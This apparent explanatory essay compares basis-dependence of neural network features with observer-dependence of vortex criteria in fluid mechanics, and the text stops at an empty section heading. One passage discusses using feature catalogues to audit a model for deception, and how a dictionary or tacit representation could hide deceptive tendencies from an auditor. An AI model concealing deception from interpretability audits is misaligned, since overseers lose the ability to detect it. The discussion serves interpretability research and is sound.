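# Whether features found in neural networks are objective or depend on the chosen basis

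## What is a feature of a neural network, and what would make it objective?

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, then applies a simple function. The weights are set by training rather than written by an engineer, so they come without labels. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability study the weights, and the numbers a network computes as it runs, to try to work out how the network arrives at its outputs.

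Researchers mostly describe neural networks in terms of features, such as a feature for Arabic text or for a dog's snout. The features they find can depend on choices such as the axes they use, the method they train, or the labels they supply. Fluid mechanics has a similar problem with vortices. The usual criteria for identifying a vortex conflict, and some give different results for observers who rotate relative to one another. Fluid dynamicists responded with a precise requirement called objectivity, under which a quantity must stay the same, or change only by a fixed rule, however the observer moves and turns. A comparable requirement for features would first need a definition of a feature, and researchers have not agreed on one.

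### Activations, axes and directions

The *activation* of a layer is the list of numbers the layer computes for one input. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, and most of the field's methods treat it that way. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the activation that researchers study most is the *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update as

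$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. The stream at any depth is therefore the input's vector plus everything the earlier layers added.

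A *basis* is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers, so the same vector has different numbers in different bases. For some activations, the choice of basis is entirely free. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. Applying any invertible matrix *M* to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model with different axes. A *function-preserving change of coordinates* is a change of this kind, which alters the internal axes and the weights together and leaves every output the same. The choice is not free inside an MLP, because the network applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately, and this distinguishes those axes from all others. The paper calls such a basis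 *privileged* and reserves the word "neuron" for its axes.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network is said to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. Beyond that, definitions differ. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. They rejected the first because some functions, such as "cat" and "car", seem to be features, while others, such as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", seem to be mixtures of features.

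Algebra alone does not favour one set of axes over another. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, with "cat" along the first axis and "car" along the second, and a picture of a cat has the activation (2, 0). Rotating the axes 45 degrees clockwise gives new axes along "cat minus car" and "cat plus car", and the same activation becomes (1.41, 1.41). Each pair of axes can be written as a blend of the other, so a reason to prefer one has to come from outside the algebra. For instance, if most pictures contain a cat or a car but seldom both, the original axes usually need only one nonzero number to describe a picture.

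The example also shows which statements depend on the axes. The number of active (non-zero) coordinates went from one to two, but the length of the arrow is still 2, because 1.41² + 1.41² ≈ 4. A quantity that stays the same under every change in some stated set is *invariant* under that set. The coordinates changed by a fixed rule, multiplication by a rotation matrix, and still describe the same arrow. An object whose coordinates change in this way is *covariant*. The "cat" direction is covariant too. It goes from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and its dot product with the activation, the amount of "cat" in the picture, is 2 in both systems.

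Whether a property counts as objective depends on the stated set of coordinate changes. If we halve the unit on the first axis instead of rotating the axes, (2, 0) becomes (4, 0), which changes the vector's length but not its number of active coordinates. The matrix *M* in the word-embedding example can stretch as well as rotate, so a claim that holds under rotation may still depend on the choice of coordinates.

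### Three ways of finding features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods by where the researcher starts. In reverse engineering, researchers first break the network into parts and then ask what each part does, which raises the question of how to carve a network "at its joints". In concept-based work, they start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that matches it.

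The oldest way to carve is to take the neurons as they come. The reading of neuron *i* is

$$a_i = e_i \cdot h$$

where $e_i$ is the *i*-th axis of the basis. A researcher collects the inputs that give the largest readings and looks for what they have in common. Sometimes the answer is clean. Often the neuron responds to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks how this can come about. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They called this *superposition*: more features than dimensions, at the cost of some interference. No choice of two axes can give each of five features an axis of its own.

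If there are more directions than axes, one can try to learn the directions from data. A *dictionary* is a list of directions from which activations can be rebuilt using a few at a time, and a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to learn one. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad L = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

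The encoder turns the activation *h* into a longer list *z*, and the decoder rebuilds *h* from it. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of *z*, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of *z* and its column of the decoder matrix form a *latent*, which has an activation on each input (the entry) and a direction (the column). People often call latents "features", which assumes an answer to the question at issue. In Barez and colleagues' account, training usually holds every decoder column at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's activation and doubling its column. The researcher therefore sets the scale of a latent by convention, because the data do not determine it.

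A *probe* belongs to concept-based work. It is a simple classifier or regressor trained on labelled activations to read off a property that the researcher chose in advance:

$$\hat y = g(w\cdot h + b)$$

For a yes-or-no property, *g* converts the result to a probability, and *w* is the direction the probe has found. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the network uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image classifier that has a dog-head detector at one layer and only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes at the layer before. A probe trained on the earlier layer will still seem to find a dog-head detector, because the probe can add up the parts itself.

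### Four meanings of "objective"

A person who asks whether a feature is objectively there may have any of four things in mind.

One sense of objectivity is *coordinate independence*, which means that a finding stays the same for every choice of axes that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Rotating the axes doesn't change an activation's length, but it can change how many coordinates are active, so "only one coordinate is active" isn't coordinate independent unless something singles out particular axes.

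Another is *repeatability*, which means getting the same result on every run of the method. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different *seeds*, the numbers that set the random starting point, can learn substantially different dictionaries, even though the network and its axes are the same.

Another criterion is whether the network *uses* the feature. Olah's dog probe may give the same answer in all coordinates and on every run, and still describe something the network has not yet computed. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model refusing a request. If activations predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes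 that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

Last, there is *agreement* among people about what a feature stands for. Calling a latent a "borzoi detector", in Barez and colleagues' example, may reflect the choices of whoever named it. Agreement is also easy to obtain. A common automated test scores a written description of a latent by how well it predicts when the latent will be active, and Joshi and colleagues point to evidence that these scores can be high even on random structure.

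The comparison with vortices applies directly to coordinate independence, since a change of observer in a fluid is a change of coordinates. It applies to repeatability only by extension, because a new seed is not a new observer but is another arbitrary choice that a finding about the network should not depend on. The comparison does not cover use or agreement. Coordinate independence is also a weak requirement. Failing it discredits a claim, but even a randomly drawn direction is as covariant as any other if it is transformed correctly when the axes change, so meeting the requirement establishes little.

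### Why a unique list would matter

Much of the interest in features comes from AI safety, where ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Elhage and colleagues hoped to overcome this limit with the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". With a complete list, one could try to show that no part of the network implements deliberate deception, and the conclusion would also hold for untested inputs. Olah described the goal as being able to claim that "a model will never lie", and called the idea vague and highly speculative.

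The plan assumes that there is one list to complete, though it would be enough if every acceptable dictionary led to the same verdict. Suppose two dictionaries rebuild a model's activations equally well, but one contains a latent for deception while the other spreads the same information over a dozen harmless-looking latents. An auditor using the second dictionary would pass the model. Showing that all acceptable dictionaries lead to the same verdict would therefore take a separate argument, beyond a good reconstruction score.

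*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) sets out the best-known doubts. Its author, Lewis Smith, worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. Smith distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He considers the weak claim well supported. The *strong feature hypothesis* combines the strong claim with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that humans can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

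Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog", for example, might be one concept or a compound of breeds. A similar ambiguity arises in a toy model that represents coloured shapes with six directions, three for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough capacity may learn nine latents instead, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". The loss given above favours this. If the six directions are at right angles and each has strength 1 when present, the six-entry dictionary has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for each picture, in units of λ. A single "red triangle" latent of unit length reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41, and the nine-latent dictionary gets a lower loss even though it doesn't match the directions the model uses.

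Smith's other doubt is whether a catalogue of features could be complete. A system can behave as if it knew something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because a deep search of possible continuations favoured it, the reasons may not be written down anywhere inside the program. If a model's deceptive tendencies were tacit, a catalogue of its features could be unique and accurate in what it listed but still omit them. These doubts count against any guarantee that a catalogue is exhaustive, but Smith does not conclude that the search for features is useless, since it can turn up real examples of worrying behaviour.

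By 2026 the cautious view had become common in the field's literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and that, as mechanisms, they are "underdetermined". Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present them as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features, and leave open whether anyone should expect a single correct description. The survey describes a pragmatic camp, which is content with tools that work on a well-chosen task, and an ambitious camp, which wants a full account of the computation in order to rule out hidden failures. The lack of a unique decomposition is a much bigger problem for the ambitious camp, since pragmatists can accept several dictionaries as long as the tool keeps working.

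Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to state claims about features without first settling the dispute. They define a feature as a subspace of the activation space (a direction is the one-dimensional case) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. They say researchers should report the *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence determines it up to a stated and harmless ambiguity, such as the order of a dictionary's entries. The requirement in fluid mechanics has much the same form, since one first specifies the permitted changes and then determines which quantities stay the same under them.

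## Why do vortex criteria disagree, and which of them change with the observer?

A vortex is, loosely, a region of fluid that swirls around a common centre, as in a hurricane. Fluid dynamicists have no agreed mathematical definition of one. *An objective perspective for classic flow classification criteria* (Martins, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) lists open questions such as whether a vortex belongs to the flow at one instant or to the paths that the fluid follows over time. To apply the most widely used criteria, researchers take the velocities at a single instant, compute a number at every point, and count the point as part of a vortex if the number passes a test. Following the paths instead takes more computing and a longer record of good data.

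Vortex criteria can conflict in two ways. Two criteria can give different results for the same observer, or one criterion can give different results for two observers moving relative to each other. The counterparts for neural networks would be two methods that find different features in the same activations, and one method that finds different features when only the axes change. Removing one kind of conflict doesn't remove the other, and in some flows all the common criteria agree on a wrong result.

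### Strain, spin and four criteria

The common criteria start from the *velocity gradient*, ∇v. This matrix records how fast each component of the velocity changes as one moves in each direction, so it describes how the fluid around a point moves relative to that point. Like any square matrix, it is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$\nabla v = S + W, \qquad S = \tfrac12(\nabla v + \nabla v^T), \qquad W = \tfrac12(\nabla v - \nabla v^T)$$

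The symmetric part *S*, the strain rate, describes how a small blob of fluid stretches along some axes and shrinks along others. The antisymmetric part *W*, the spin, describes how the blob turns as if it were solid. *Vorticity*, the usual measure of spin, is twice the rate of that turning.

Vorticity alone is a poor test for a vortex. In a river that runs faster in the middle than at the bank, a blob of water near the bank turns as it drifts downstream, but the water isn't swirling around anything. The criteria therefore compare spin with strain, or use some other sign of swirling.

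The *Q-criterion* makes the comparison directly. *An Objective Measure of Unsteadiness* (2025) traces it to a two-dimensional test by Okubo and Weiss, which Hunt, Wray and Moin extended to three dimensions in 1988:

$$Q = \tfrac12\left(\|W\|^2 - \|S\|^2\right) > 0$$

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. By this definition, a vortex is a region where spin exceeds strain. Near the river bank the two are equal, so *Q* is zero.

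Chong, Perry and Cantwell's *Δ-criterion* (1990) concerns the pattern of motion around the point. An eigenvector of ∇v is a direction in which the neighbouring fluid moves straight towards the point or straight away from it. If two of the three eigenvalues are complex numbers, there is a plane that contains no such direction, and the fluid in that plane has to spiral or circle. For an incompressible fluid, one whose volume stays the same, this happens when

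$$\Delta = \left(\frac{Q}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\frac{\det \nabla v}{2}\right)^2 > 0$$

*Swirling strength* uses the same pair of complex eigenvalues, λ_cr ± iλ_ci. The imaginary part, λ_ci, is the rate of turning, so one full turn takes 2π/λ_ci. The real part, λ_cr, is the rate at which the spiral widens or tightens. *On the effectiveness of local vortex identification criteria in the compressed representation* (2020) notes that λ_ci > 0 is equivalent to Δ > 0. In practice, though, researchers require λ_ci to exceed a cut-off they choose.

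Jeong and Hussain's *λ₂-criterion* (1995) is based on pressure. *Evaluation of Vortex Criteria by Virtue of the Quadruple Decomposition* (2024) explains that swirling fluid tends to fly outwards and that lower pressure at the centre holds it in. Jeong and Hussain dropped some terms from the equations of motion to derive a condition for a pressure minimum within a plane. The condition is that the middle of the three eigenvalues of *S*² + *W*² must be negative.

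In a two-dimensional, incompressible flow, all four criteria are equivalent. The eigenvalues of ∇v are then ±√(−*Q*), which are imaginary exactly when *Q* is positive, and λ₂ equals −*Q*. *Explicit Unsteady Navier-Stokes Solutions and their Analysis via Local Vortex Criteria* (Pedergnana, Oettinger and colleagues, 2019) shows that the criteria still agree if the flow also has a constant velocity in the third dimension.

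### Conflicts between criteria

In a genuinely three-dimensional flow the criteria come apart. Kolář and Šístek (2024), in *Two complementary eigen-based geometric properties of a vortex*, use a simple case that resembles a bath drain. The fluid turns about a vertical axis at rate *r*, flows in towards the axis at rate *s*, and stretches along the axis at rate 2*s* to conserve volume:

$$\nabla v = \begin{pmatrix} -s & -r & 0 \\ r & -s & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2s \end{pmatrix}$$

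For this matrix, *Q* = *r*² − 3*s*² and λ₂ = *s*² − *r*², while Δ is positive whenever the fluid turns at all. If *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the flow is a vortex by the Δ-criterion but not by the other two. At *r* = 1.5 it is also a vortex by the λ₂-criterion, but it is a vortex by the *Q*-criterion only when *r* exceeds 1.73.

The slow case shows how permissive the Δ-criterion is. At *r* = 0.5 the fluid spirals, but one turn takes 12.6 units of time, and by then its distance from the axis has shrunk by a factor of almost 300,000. Kolář and Šístek use the example, in which the strain can be arbitrarily large, to correct an often-quoted statement from Chong and colleagues' own paper that complex eigenvalues mean rotation dominates strain.

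In 2005 Chakraborty, Balachandar and Adrian, in *On the relationships between local vortex identification schemes*, examined how far such conflicts reflect real differences between the criteria. They introduced a measure of how compact the spiral is, the ratio λ_cr/λ_ci. A large ratio means that the fluid moves a long way in or out during each turn. For incompressible flow, *Q* depends on this ratio in a simple way:

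$$Q = \lambda_{ci}^2\left[1 - 3\left(\frac{\lambda_{cr}}{\lambda_{ci}}\right)^2\right]$$

*Q* > 0 requires that the fluid spirals and that the ratio is below about 0.58 in size, whereas Δ > 0 requires only that the fluid spirals. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the criteria using cut-offs at zero and above zero, and found that their proposed cut-offs gave similar-looking vortices. A follow-up paper, *Local vortex identification criteria* (Chakraborty, Balachandar and Adrian, 2006), applied "equivalent thresholds" to the wake of a sphere and to turbulent channel flow, again with remarkably similar results.

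Much of the disagreement in such flows is therefore about where to set the cut-off, and researchers can reduce it by setting cut-offs consistently. But the evidence is only that the structures resemble each other in particular turbulent flows, so it doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. It also doesn't establish what the cut-off should be. Pedergnana and colleagues complain that people routinely choose it to match their intuition or to produce an attractive picture, and that the resulting surfaces are highly sensitive to this choice.

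Some conflicts give a reason to prefer one criterion over another. A vortex ought to get stronger when the fluid spins faster and the strain stays fixed, but with swirling strength it can vanish and come back. In *Disappearing vortex problem in vortex identification*, Kolář and Šístek (2022) give a case where the ratio of vorticity to strain rises through 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and the criterion gives no vortex, a vortex, no vortex, and a vortex again. Chakraborty and colleagues had found this behaviour in 2005 and removed it by limiting the ratio λ_cr/λ_ci. Kolář and Šístek proved that *Q* and λ₂ never behave this way.

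### What changes for a rotating observer

All of these comparisons assume a single observer. Now suppose that one observer uses coordinates *x* and another uses coordinates *y*, with

$$x = \mathbf{Q}(t)\,y + b(t)$$

The bold **Q**(*t*) is a rotation matrix, unrelated to the number *Q*, and the vector *b*(*t*) is a shift of the origin. Both can vary with time in any smooth way, so the second observer may drift, accelerate or rotate. A number is objective if it has the same value for all such observers. A matrix is objective if it follows the *tensor rule*, which means that when the first observer obtains *A*, the second obtains **Q**ᵀ*A***Q**.

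Velocity fails the requirement. Differentiating the equation above with respect to time and solving for the velocity in the *y* coordinates gives

$$\tilde v = \mathbf{Q}^T\left(v - \dot{\mathbf{Q}}\,y - \dot b\right)$$

where a dot marks a rate of change in time and a tilde marks what the second observer measures. The two subtracted terms are the observer's own turning and drifting. To get the velocity gradient, differentiate again, this time with respect to position *y*. The drift is the same everywhere at a given instant, so it drops out, but the turning does not:

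$$\nabla\tilde v = \mathbf{Q}^T(\nabla v)\,\mathbf{Q} - \mathbf{Q}^T\dot{\mathbf{Q}}$$

The extra term is antisymmetric. Every rotation matrix satisfies **Q**ᵀ**Q** = *I*, and differentiating this identity shows that **Q**ᵀ**Q̇** plus its own transpose is zero. The whole term therefore goes into the spin and none of it into the strain:

$$\tilde S = \mathbf{Q}^T S\,\mathbf{Q}, \qquad \tilde W = \mathbf{Q}^T W\,\mathbf{Q} - \mathbf{Q}^T\dot{\mathbf{Q}}$$

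Strain is objective, but spin is not, because the rule for transforming *W* between observers has an extra term. *Q*, Δ, λ₂ and λ_ci all depend on *W*, so this term makes them change with the observer. Without it, every observer would get the same values, because sums of squares and eigenvalues don't change under the tensor rule.

Banko and Eaton (2019), in *A frame-invariant definition of the Q-criterion*, give a simple example in which a body of fluid turns like a solid disc at 2 radians per unit of time. An observer who doesn't turn finds *Q* = 4, which indicates a vortex, while one who turns with the fluid sees no motion and finds *Q* = 0, which doesn't. Observers who turn at rates in between get values between 0 and 4.

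Before 2005, according to Martins and colleagues, people required only *Galilean invariance* of a vortex definition. A definition meets this requirement if it gives the same result for observers who move at a constant velocity relative to one another without rotating. For these observers **Q̇** is zero, so the extra term vanishes and all four criteria pass. They would also pass for an observer who accelerates in a straight line, as Banko and Eaton point out for *Q*, because *b* has already dropped out of the gradient. Galilean invariance is the weaker requirement because it doesn't cover rotating observers, and rotation is the only motion that affects these criteria.

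Lugt warned in 1979 that the patterns people read as vortices change with the observer, and that a circulating pattern at one instant does not necessarily mean that fluid is moving around a common axis. Haller's 2005 paper *An objective definition of a vortex* addressed this concern with the stricter requirement that the definition be invariant under every change of the form above.

The argument for the stricter requirement is that people want vortices to explain facts that do not depend on the observer, such as whether two patches of fluid mix, how much heat a flow carries and how far a dissolved polymer stretches. Martins and colleagues argue that an observer-dependent vortex is a weak candidate for explaining any of them. *Objective Eulerian Coherent Structures* (2015) makes a similar argument from particle paths. A coherent structure consists of trajectories, which exist independently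 of coordinates, so a criterion that picks out different bodies of fluid for different observers can't be identifying such structures correctly for all of them.

### One flow, several observers

A single flow makes the problem concrete. Pedergnana and Kogelbauer (2025), in *Objective detection of coherent vortices from instantaneous flow data*, use a family of flows that generalizes an example of Haller's:

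$$v = \begin{pmatrix} -\sin Ct & \cos Ct - \frac{w}{2} \\ \cos Ct + \frac{w}{2} & \sin Ct \end{pmatrix} x$$

The flow is planar and exactly satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The *spin parameter* *w* is the vorticity, so the fluid turns at a rate of *w*/2. The axes of stretching and shrinking turn at a rate of *C*/2, where *C* is the *strain-axis parameter*. The strain has a constant strength of 1.

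Computing *Q* takes two steps. The spin matrix has entries ±*w*/2, so ‖*W*‖² = *w*²/2. The squared entries of the strain matrix add up to 2 at every moment, since sin² + cos² = 1. Therefore

$$Q = \tfrac12\left(\frac{w^2}{2} - 2\right) = \frac{w^2}{4} - 1$$

The parameter *C* does not appear. Because the flow is planar and incompressible, the same formula settles the verdict of the other three criteria.

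To find out what the fluid really does, one can switch to an observer who turns with the strain axes, at a rate of *C*/2. For this observer the strain axes stand still, the spin parameter becomes *w* − *C*, and the velocities no longer change with time:

$$\dot y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 - \frac{w-C}{2} \\ 1 + \frac{w-C}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix} y, \qquad \lambda = \pm\sqrt{1 - \frac{(w-C)^2}{4}}$$

When a matrix is constant, its eigenvalues determine the paths. If |*w* − *C*| is greater than 2, the eigenvalues are imaginary and each particle moves around a closed ellipse. If it is less than 2, one eigenvalue is positive and neighbouring particles separate exponentially. Rotating back to the original axes changes the shape of the paths but not the distance between any two particles, so all observers agree on whether neighbouring particles separate exponentially.

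More generally, an observer who turns at rate *k* measures a spin parameter of *w* − 2*k* and a strain-axis parameter of *C* − 2*k*. Both shift by the same amount, so *w* − *C* is the same for every observer. The table shows two flows, each as measured by three observers.

| Flow | Observer's rate of turning | *w* | *C* | *Q* | Vortex by *Q*? | *w* − *C* | Actual motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
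| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | yes | 0 | particles separate |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | borderline | 0 | particles separate |
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no | 0 | particles separate |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | no | −4 | particles circle |
| B | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | borderline | −4 | particles circle |
| B | 2 | −4 | 0 | 3 | yes | −4 | particles circle |

In flow A, the observer who doesn't turn finds *Q* = 3 and would report a vortex covering the whole plane. But two particles that start a millimetre apart along the stretching axis are about 15 centimetres apart after five units of time. The observer turning at rate 2 finds strain but no spin, and correctly reports no vortex. In flow B, the observer who doesn't turn measures no vorticity anywhere, finds *Q* = −1 and would wrongly report no vortex. Every particle in that flow keeps circling the origin, at a distance that varies by a factor of at most 1.73.

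Strain can stretch a line of fluid without limit only if the line stays near the stretching axis. In flow A, the fluid and the axis turn together at a rate of 2, so the same line keeps stretching. In flow B, the axis turns but the fluid's spin is zero, so each line alternately stretches and shrinks, and the effects cancel over a cycle. Whether a line keeps stretching depends on whether the fluid's turning rate relative to the strain axes, |*w* − *C*|/2, exceeds the strain rate of 1. The Q-criterion instead compares the strain rate with |*w*|/2, the fluid's turning rate relative to the observer.

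### Could one observer simply be right?

If everyone used the same observer, each flow would have a single value of *Q*. The natural choice is an *inertial* observer, who neither turns nor accelerates, so no fictitious forces such as centrifugal force appear in their equations. But this wouldn't ensure that *Q* is right about the paths, since the observer who doesn't turn is the one who gets both flows in the table wrong.

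The inertial value still measures something physical. Banko and Eaton simulated small particles much denser than the fluid in the mirror image of flow A, where *Q* is also 3. A cloud of tracers, which follow the fluid exactly, stretched into an ellipse and kept its volume. A cloud of heavy particles expanded, because the pressure forces that keep the fluid turning are too weak to keep heavier particles on the same paths. When the particles had little inertia, the cloud thinned at the rate predicted by a formula containing the inertial *Q*. So *Q* = 3 is a good guide to whether flow A throws out heavy particles but not to whether the fluid stays together, and people studying sediment could reasonably want a different quantity from people studying mixing.

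Another candidate is the observer who sees a steady flow, in which the velocity at each point stays constant over time. In both flows, this observer turns at rate 2 and reaches the correct verdicts. The choice works here only because such an observer exists. Pedergnana and colleagues, citing Lugt, note that truly unsteady flows have no distinguished frame of reference.

The example in the table is a linear flow, which fills the whole plane and can't contain a vortex with an edge. To remove this limitation, Pedergnana and colleagues added small quadratic or cubic terms that keep the flow an exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations. They then determined the true motion by recording the positions of particles once per period of the flow. In one case, *Q* was positive in a region around the origin that looked like a bounded vortex, but chaotic mixing swept nearly all the fluid out of it.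 In another, the particles formed a real, bounded vortex around the origin where *Q* was negative, while *Q* was positive in two areas on either side that contained no vortex. Even where *Q* correctly indicated a vortex at the centre, it gave the wrong shape and missed six smaller vortices around it. Adding a constant velocity in the third dimension turns these into three-dimensional flows on which the other criteria make the same mistakes. Pedergnana and colleagues built these flows to expose errors, so the examples prove that such errors can occur in exact solutions but give little evidence of how common they are.

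Matching the cut-offs, which helped with conflicts between criteria, cannot help here, because the criteria already agree. Nor would a cleverer formula for combining *S* and *W*. At time zero the matrix of the linear flow is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 - \frac{w}{2} \\ 1 + \frac{w}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and *C* has dropped out. A flow with *w* = 4 and *C* = 0 therefore has exactly the same velocities at that instant as flow A. Its particles circle for ever, and those of flow A separate. No test that uses only the velocities at one instant can classify both correctly. A repaired criterion needs information about how the flow changes over time, either by following the particles or by measuring how the strain axes turn.

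## Can a frame-dependent criterion be repaired, and is the repair enough?

Researchers who want a vortex criterion that all observers agree on can build a new one from objective quantities, or take a familiar one such as *Q* and remove the part that depends on the observer. The linear flows that *Q* misclassifies are a convenient test of both approaches. Neighbouring particles separate in flow A (*w* = 4, *C* = 4) and circle in flow B (*w* = 0, *C* = 4).

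### Criteria that are objective by construction

Haller's 2005 definition relies on strain, which is objective, and follows it along the paths of particles. Let ξ be a short line of fluid that moves with the flow. The strain rate *S* determines how fast its length changes, and a second matrix *M* determines how fast the stretching itself changes:

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}|\xi|^2 = \xi\cdot S\xi, \qquad \tfrac12\frac{d^2}{dt^2}|\xi|^2 = \xi\cdot M\xi, \qquad M = \frac{DS}{Dt} + S\,\nabla v + (\nabla v)^T S$$

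Here *DS*/*Dt* is the rate of change of *S* at the moving particle. At any moment, some lines are neither stretching nor shrinking. If all of these lines are about to stretch, neighbouring fluid is separating. If some are about to stretch and others to shrink, the stretching doesn't persist. Haller counts a set of particles that stay in this second condition as a vortex.

The definition classifies both linear flows correctly. For an observer who turns with the strain axes, the lines that aren't stretching lie along the coordinate axes, where *M* takes the values 2 + (*w* − *C*) and 2 − (*w* − *C*). In flow A both values are 2, so there is no vortex. In flow B they are −2 and 6, so there is a vortex.

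It does less well in more realistic flows. In *Generic Objective Vortices for Flow Visualization*, Günther, Gross and Theisel (2017) applied it to a simulated wake behind a square cylinder and found that it also marked areas that were not vortices. In *An Objective Vortex Identification Method*, Yu, Wang and Liu (2022) object that it doesn't measure how strongly the fluid rotates.

Haller, Hadjighasem and colleagues (2015), in *Defining Coherent Vortices Objectively from the Vorticity*, started from vorticity instead. Vorticity is not objective, but an observer's turning adds the same amount to it at every point. The average over the whole body of fluid shifts by that amount too, so the difference from the average stays the same apart from a rotation, which doesn't affect its length. They add up this length along the path of each particle to get the *Lagrangian-averaged vorticity deviation*,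 or LAVD:

$$\mathrm{LAVD}(x_0) = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left|\,\omega(x(s),s) - \bar\omega(s)\,\right| ds$$

The particle starts at *x*₀, ω is the vorticity along its path, and ω̄ is the average vorticity. A vortex is a nested set of closed, convex surfaces of constant LAVD, with LAVD decreasing from the centre outwards. The outermost convex surface is the vortex's boundary.

This definition also has a proven connection to how floating particles behave. In large-scale ocean flows, in the limit where the Earth's rotation dominates, light particles collect exactly at the LAVD centres of vortices that turn in the same direction as the Earth.

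LAVD finds a vortex by its contrast with the surroundings. In a linear flow the vorticity is the same everywhere, so LAVD is zero and indicates no vortex in either A or B. That is correct for A, but particles in B do circle, so the result is defensible there only if we require a vortex to have an edge.

The averaging in LAVD also requires velocity data over a large enough area, which a few drifting buoys can't supply, as *Quasi-Objective Eddy Visualization from Sparse Drifter Data* (2021) points out. Real eddies are rarely perfectly convex, so people choose a tolerance. *Role of Coherent Eddies in Potential Vorticity Transport in Two-layer Quasigeostrophic Turbulence* (2019), for example, allowed eddies to deviate from a disc by up to 75%.

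### Three repairs

With a general repair, people would not have to invent a new criterion each time. The classical criteria depend on the observer only through the spin *W*, so most attempts replace *W* with a quantity that the observer's rotation does not affect.

One repair uses *relative spin*, which Drouot and Lucius proposed in 1976. It is the fluid's rate of rotation at each point minus the rate at which the strain axes, the directions of stretching and shrinking, turn as the fluid moves along. In the linear flow the axes turn at *C*/2 and the fluid at *w*/2, so the repaired *Q* is (*w* − *C*)²/4 − 1, which gives the right answer for both flows. Günther and colleagues' cylinder wake was a harder test. The vortices there drift downstream at an almost constant velocity, so the ordinary λ₂-criterion already works well and a good repair should agree with it. The relative-spin version of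 λ₂ disagreed, marking vortices where there were none.

Another repair subtracts the average spin of the surrounding fluid, using the same cancellation as LAVD. *The Objective Deformation Component of a Velocity Field* (2022), by Kaszás, Pedergnana and Haller, similarly subtracts the rigid motion, a combination of drifting and turning, that is closest to the motion of the whole body of fluid. They report that the remaining velocity gave more insight into some of their example flows but not into others.

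Günther and colleagues instead looked for the observer who sees the flow as nearly steady as possible. The attraction of a steady flow is that particles follow the instantaneous streamlines, so a criterion based on one instant has a better chance of being right about the paths. Around each point they take a small region *U* and search for the observer who minimizes

$$\int_U \left\|\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial t}\right\|^2 dV$$

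where *v*\* is the velocity that this observer measures. In two dimensions the search has six unknowns, which describe the observer's drift and turning and how fast each of these changes. A change of variables makes the problem linear, so a computer can solve it quickly at every grid point. One then applies λ₂, or any similar criterion, to the velocities in the chosen frame.

They tried this on a flow much like flow A. For an observer who saw the flow as steady, λ₂ was about 1, meaning no vortex. For an observer turning at rate 2, it was about −3, which falsely indicates a vortex, and the repair brought it back to about 1. They first had to add a small cubic term to the flow, because a purely linear flow also looks steady to an observer moving with any of its particles, and so has no unique steadiest frame. In the cylinder wake, their version of λ₂ agreed with the ordinary one.

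With this method, observers agree because they all search the same set of candidate frames and select the same one. Günther and colleagues note that any other rule for selecting a special frame would also be objective. Objectivity is therefore no reason to prefer the steadiest frame, and that choice has to be justified by the link between steady flow and particle paths.

### The dispute of 2021

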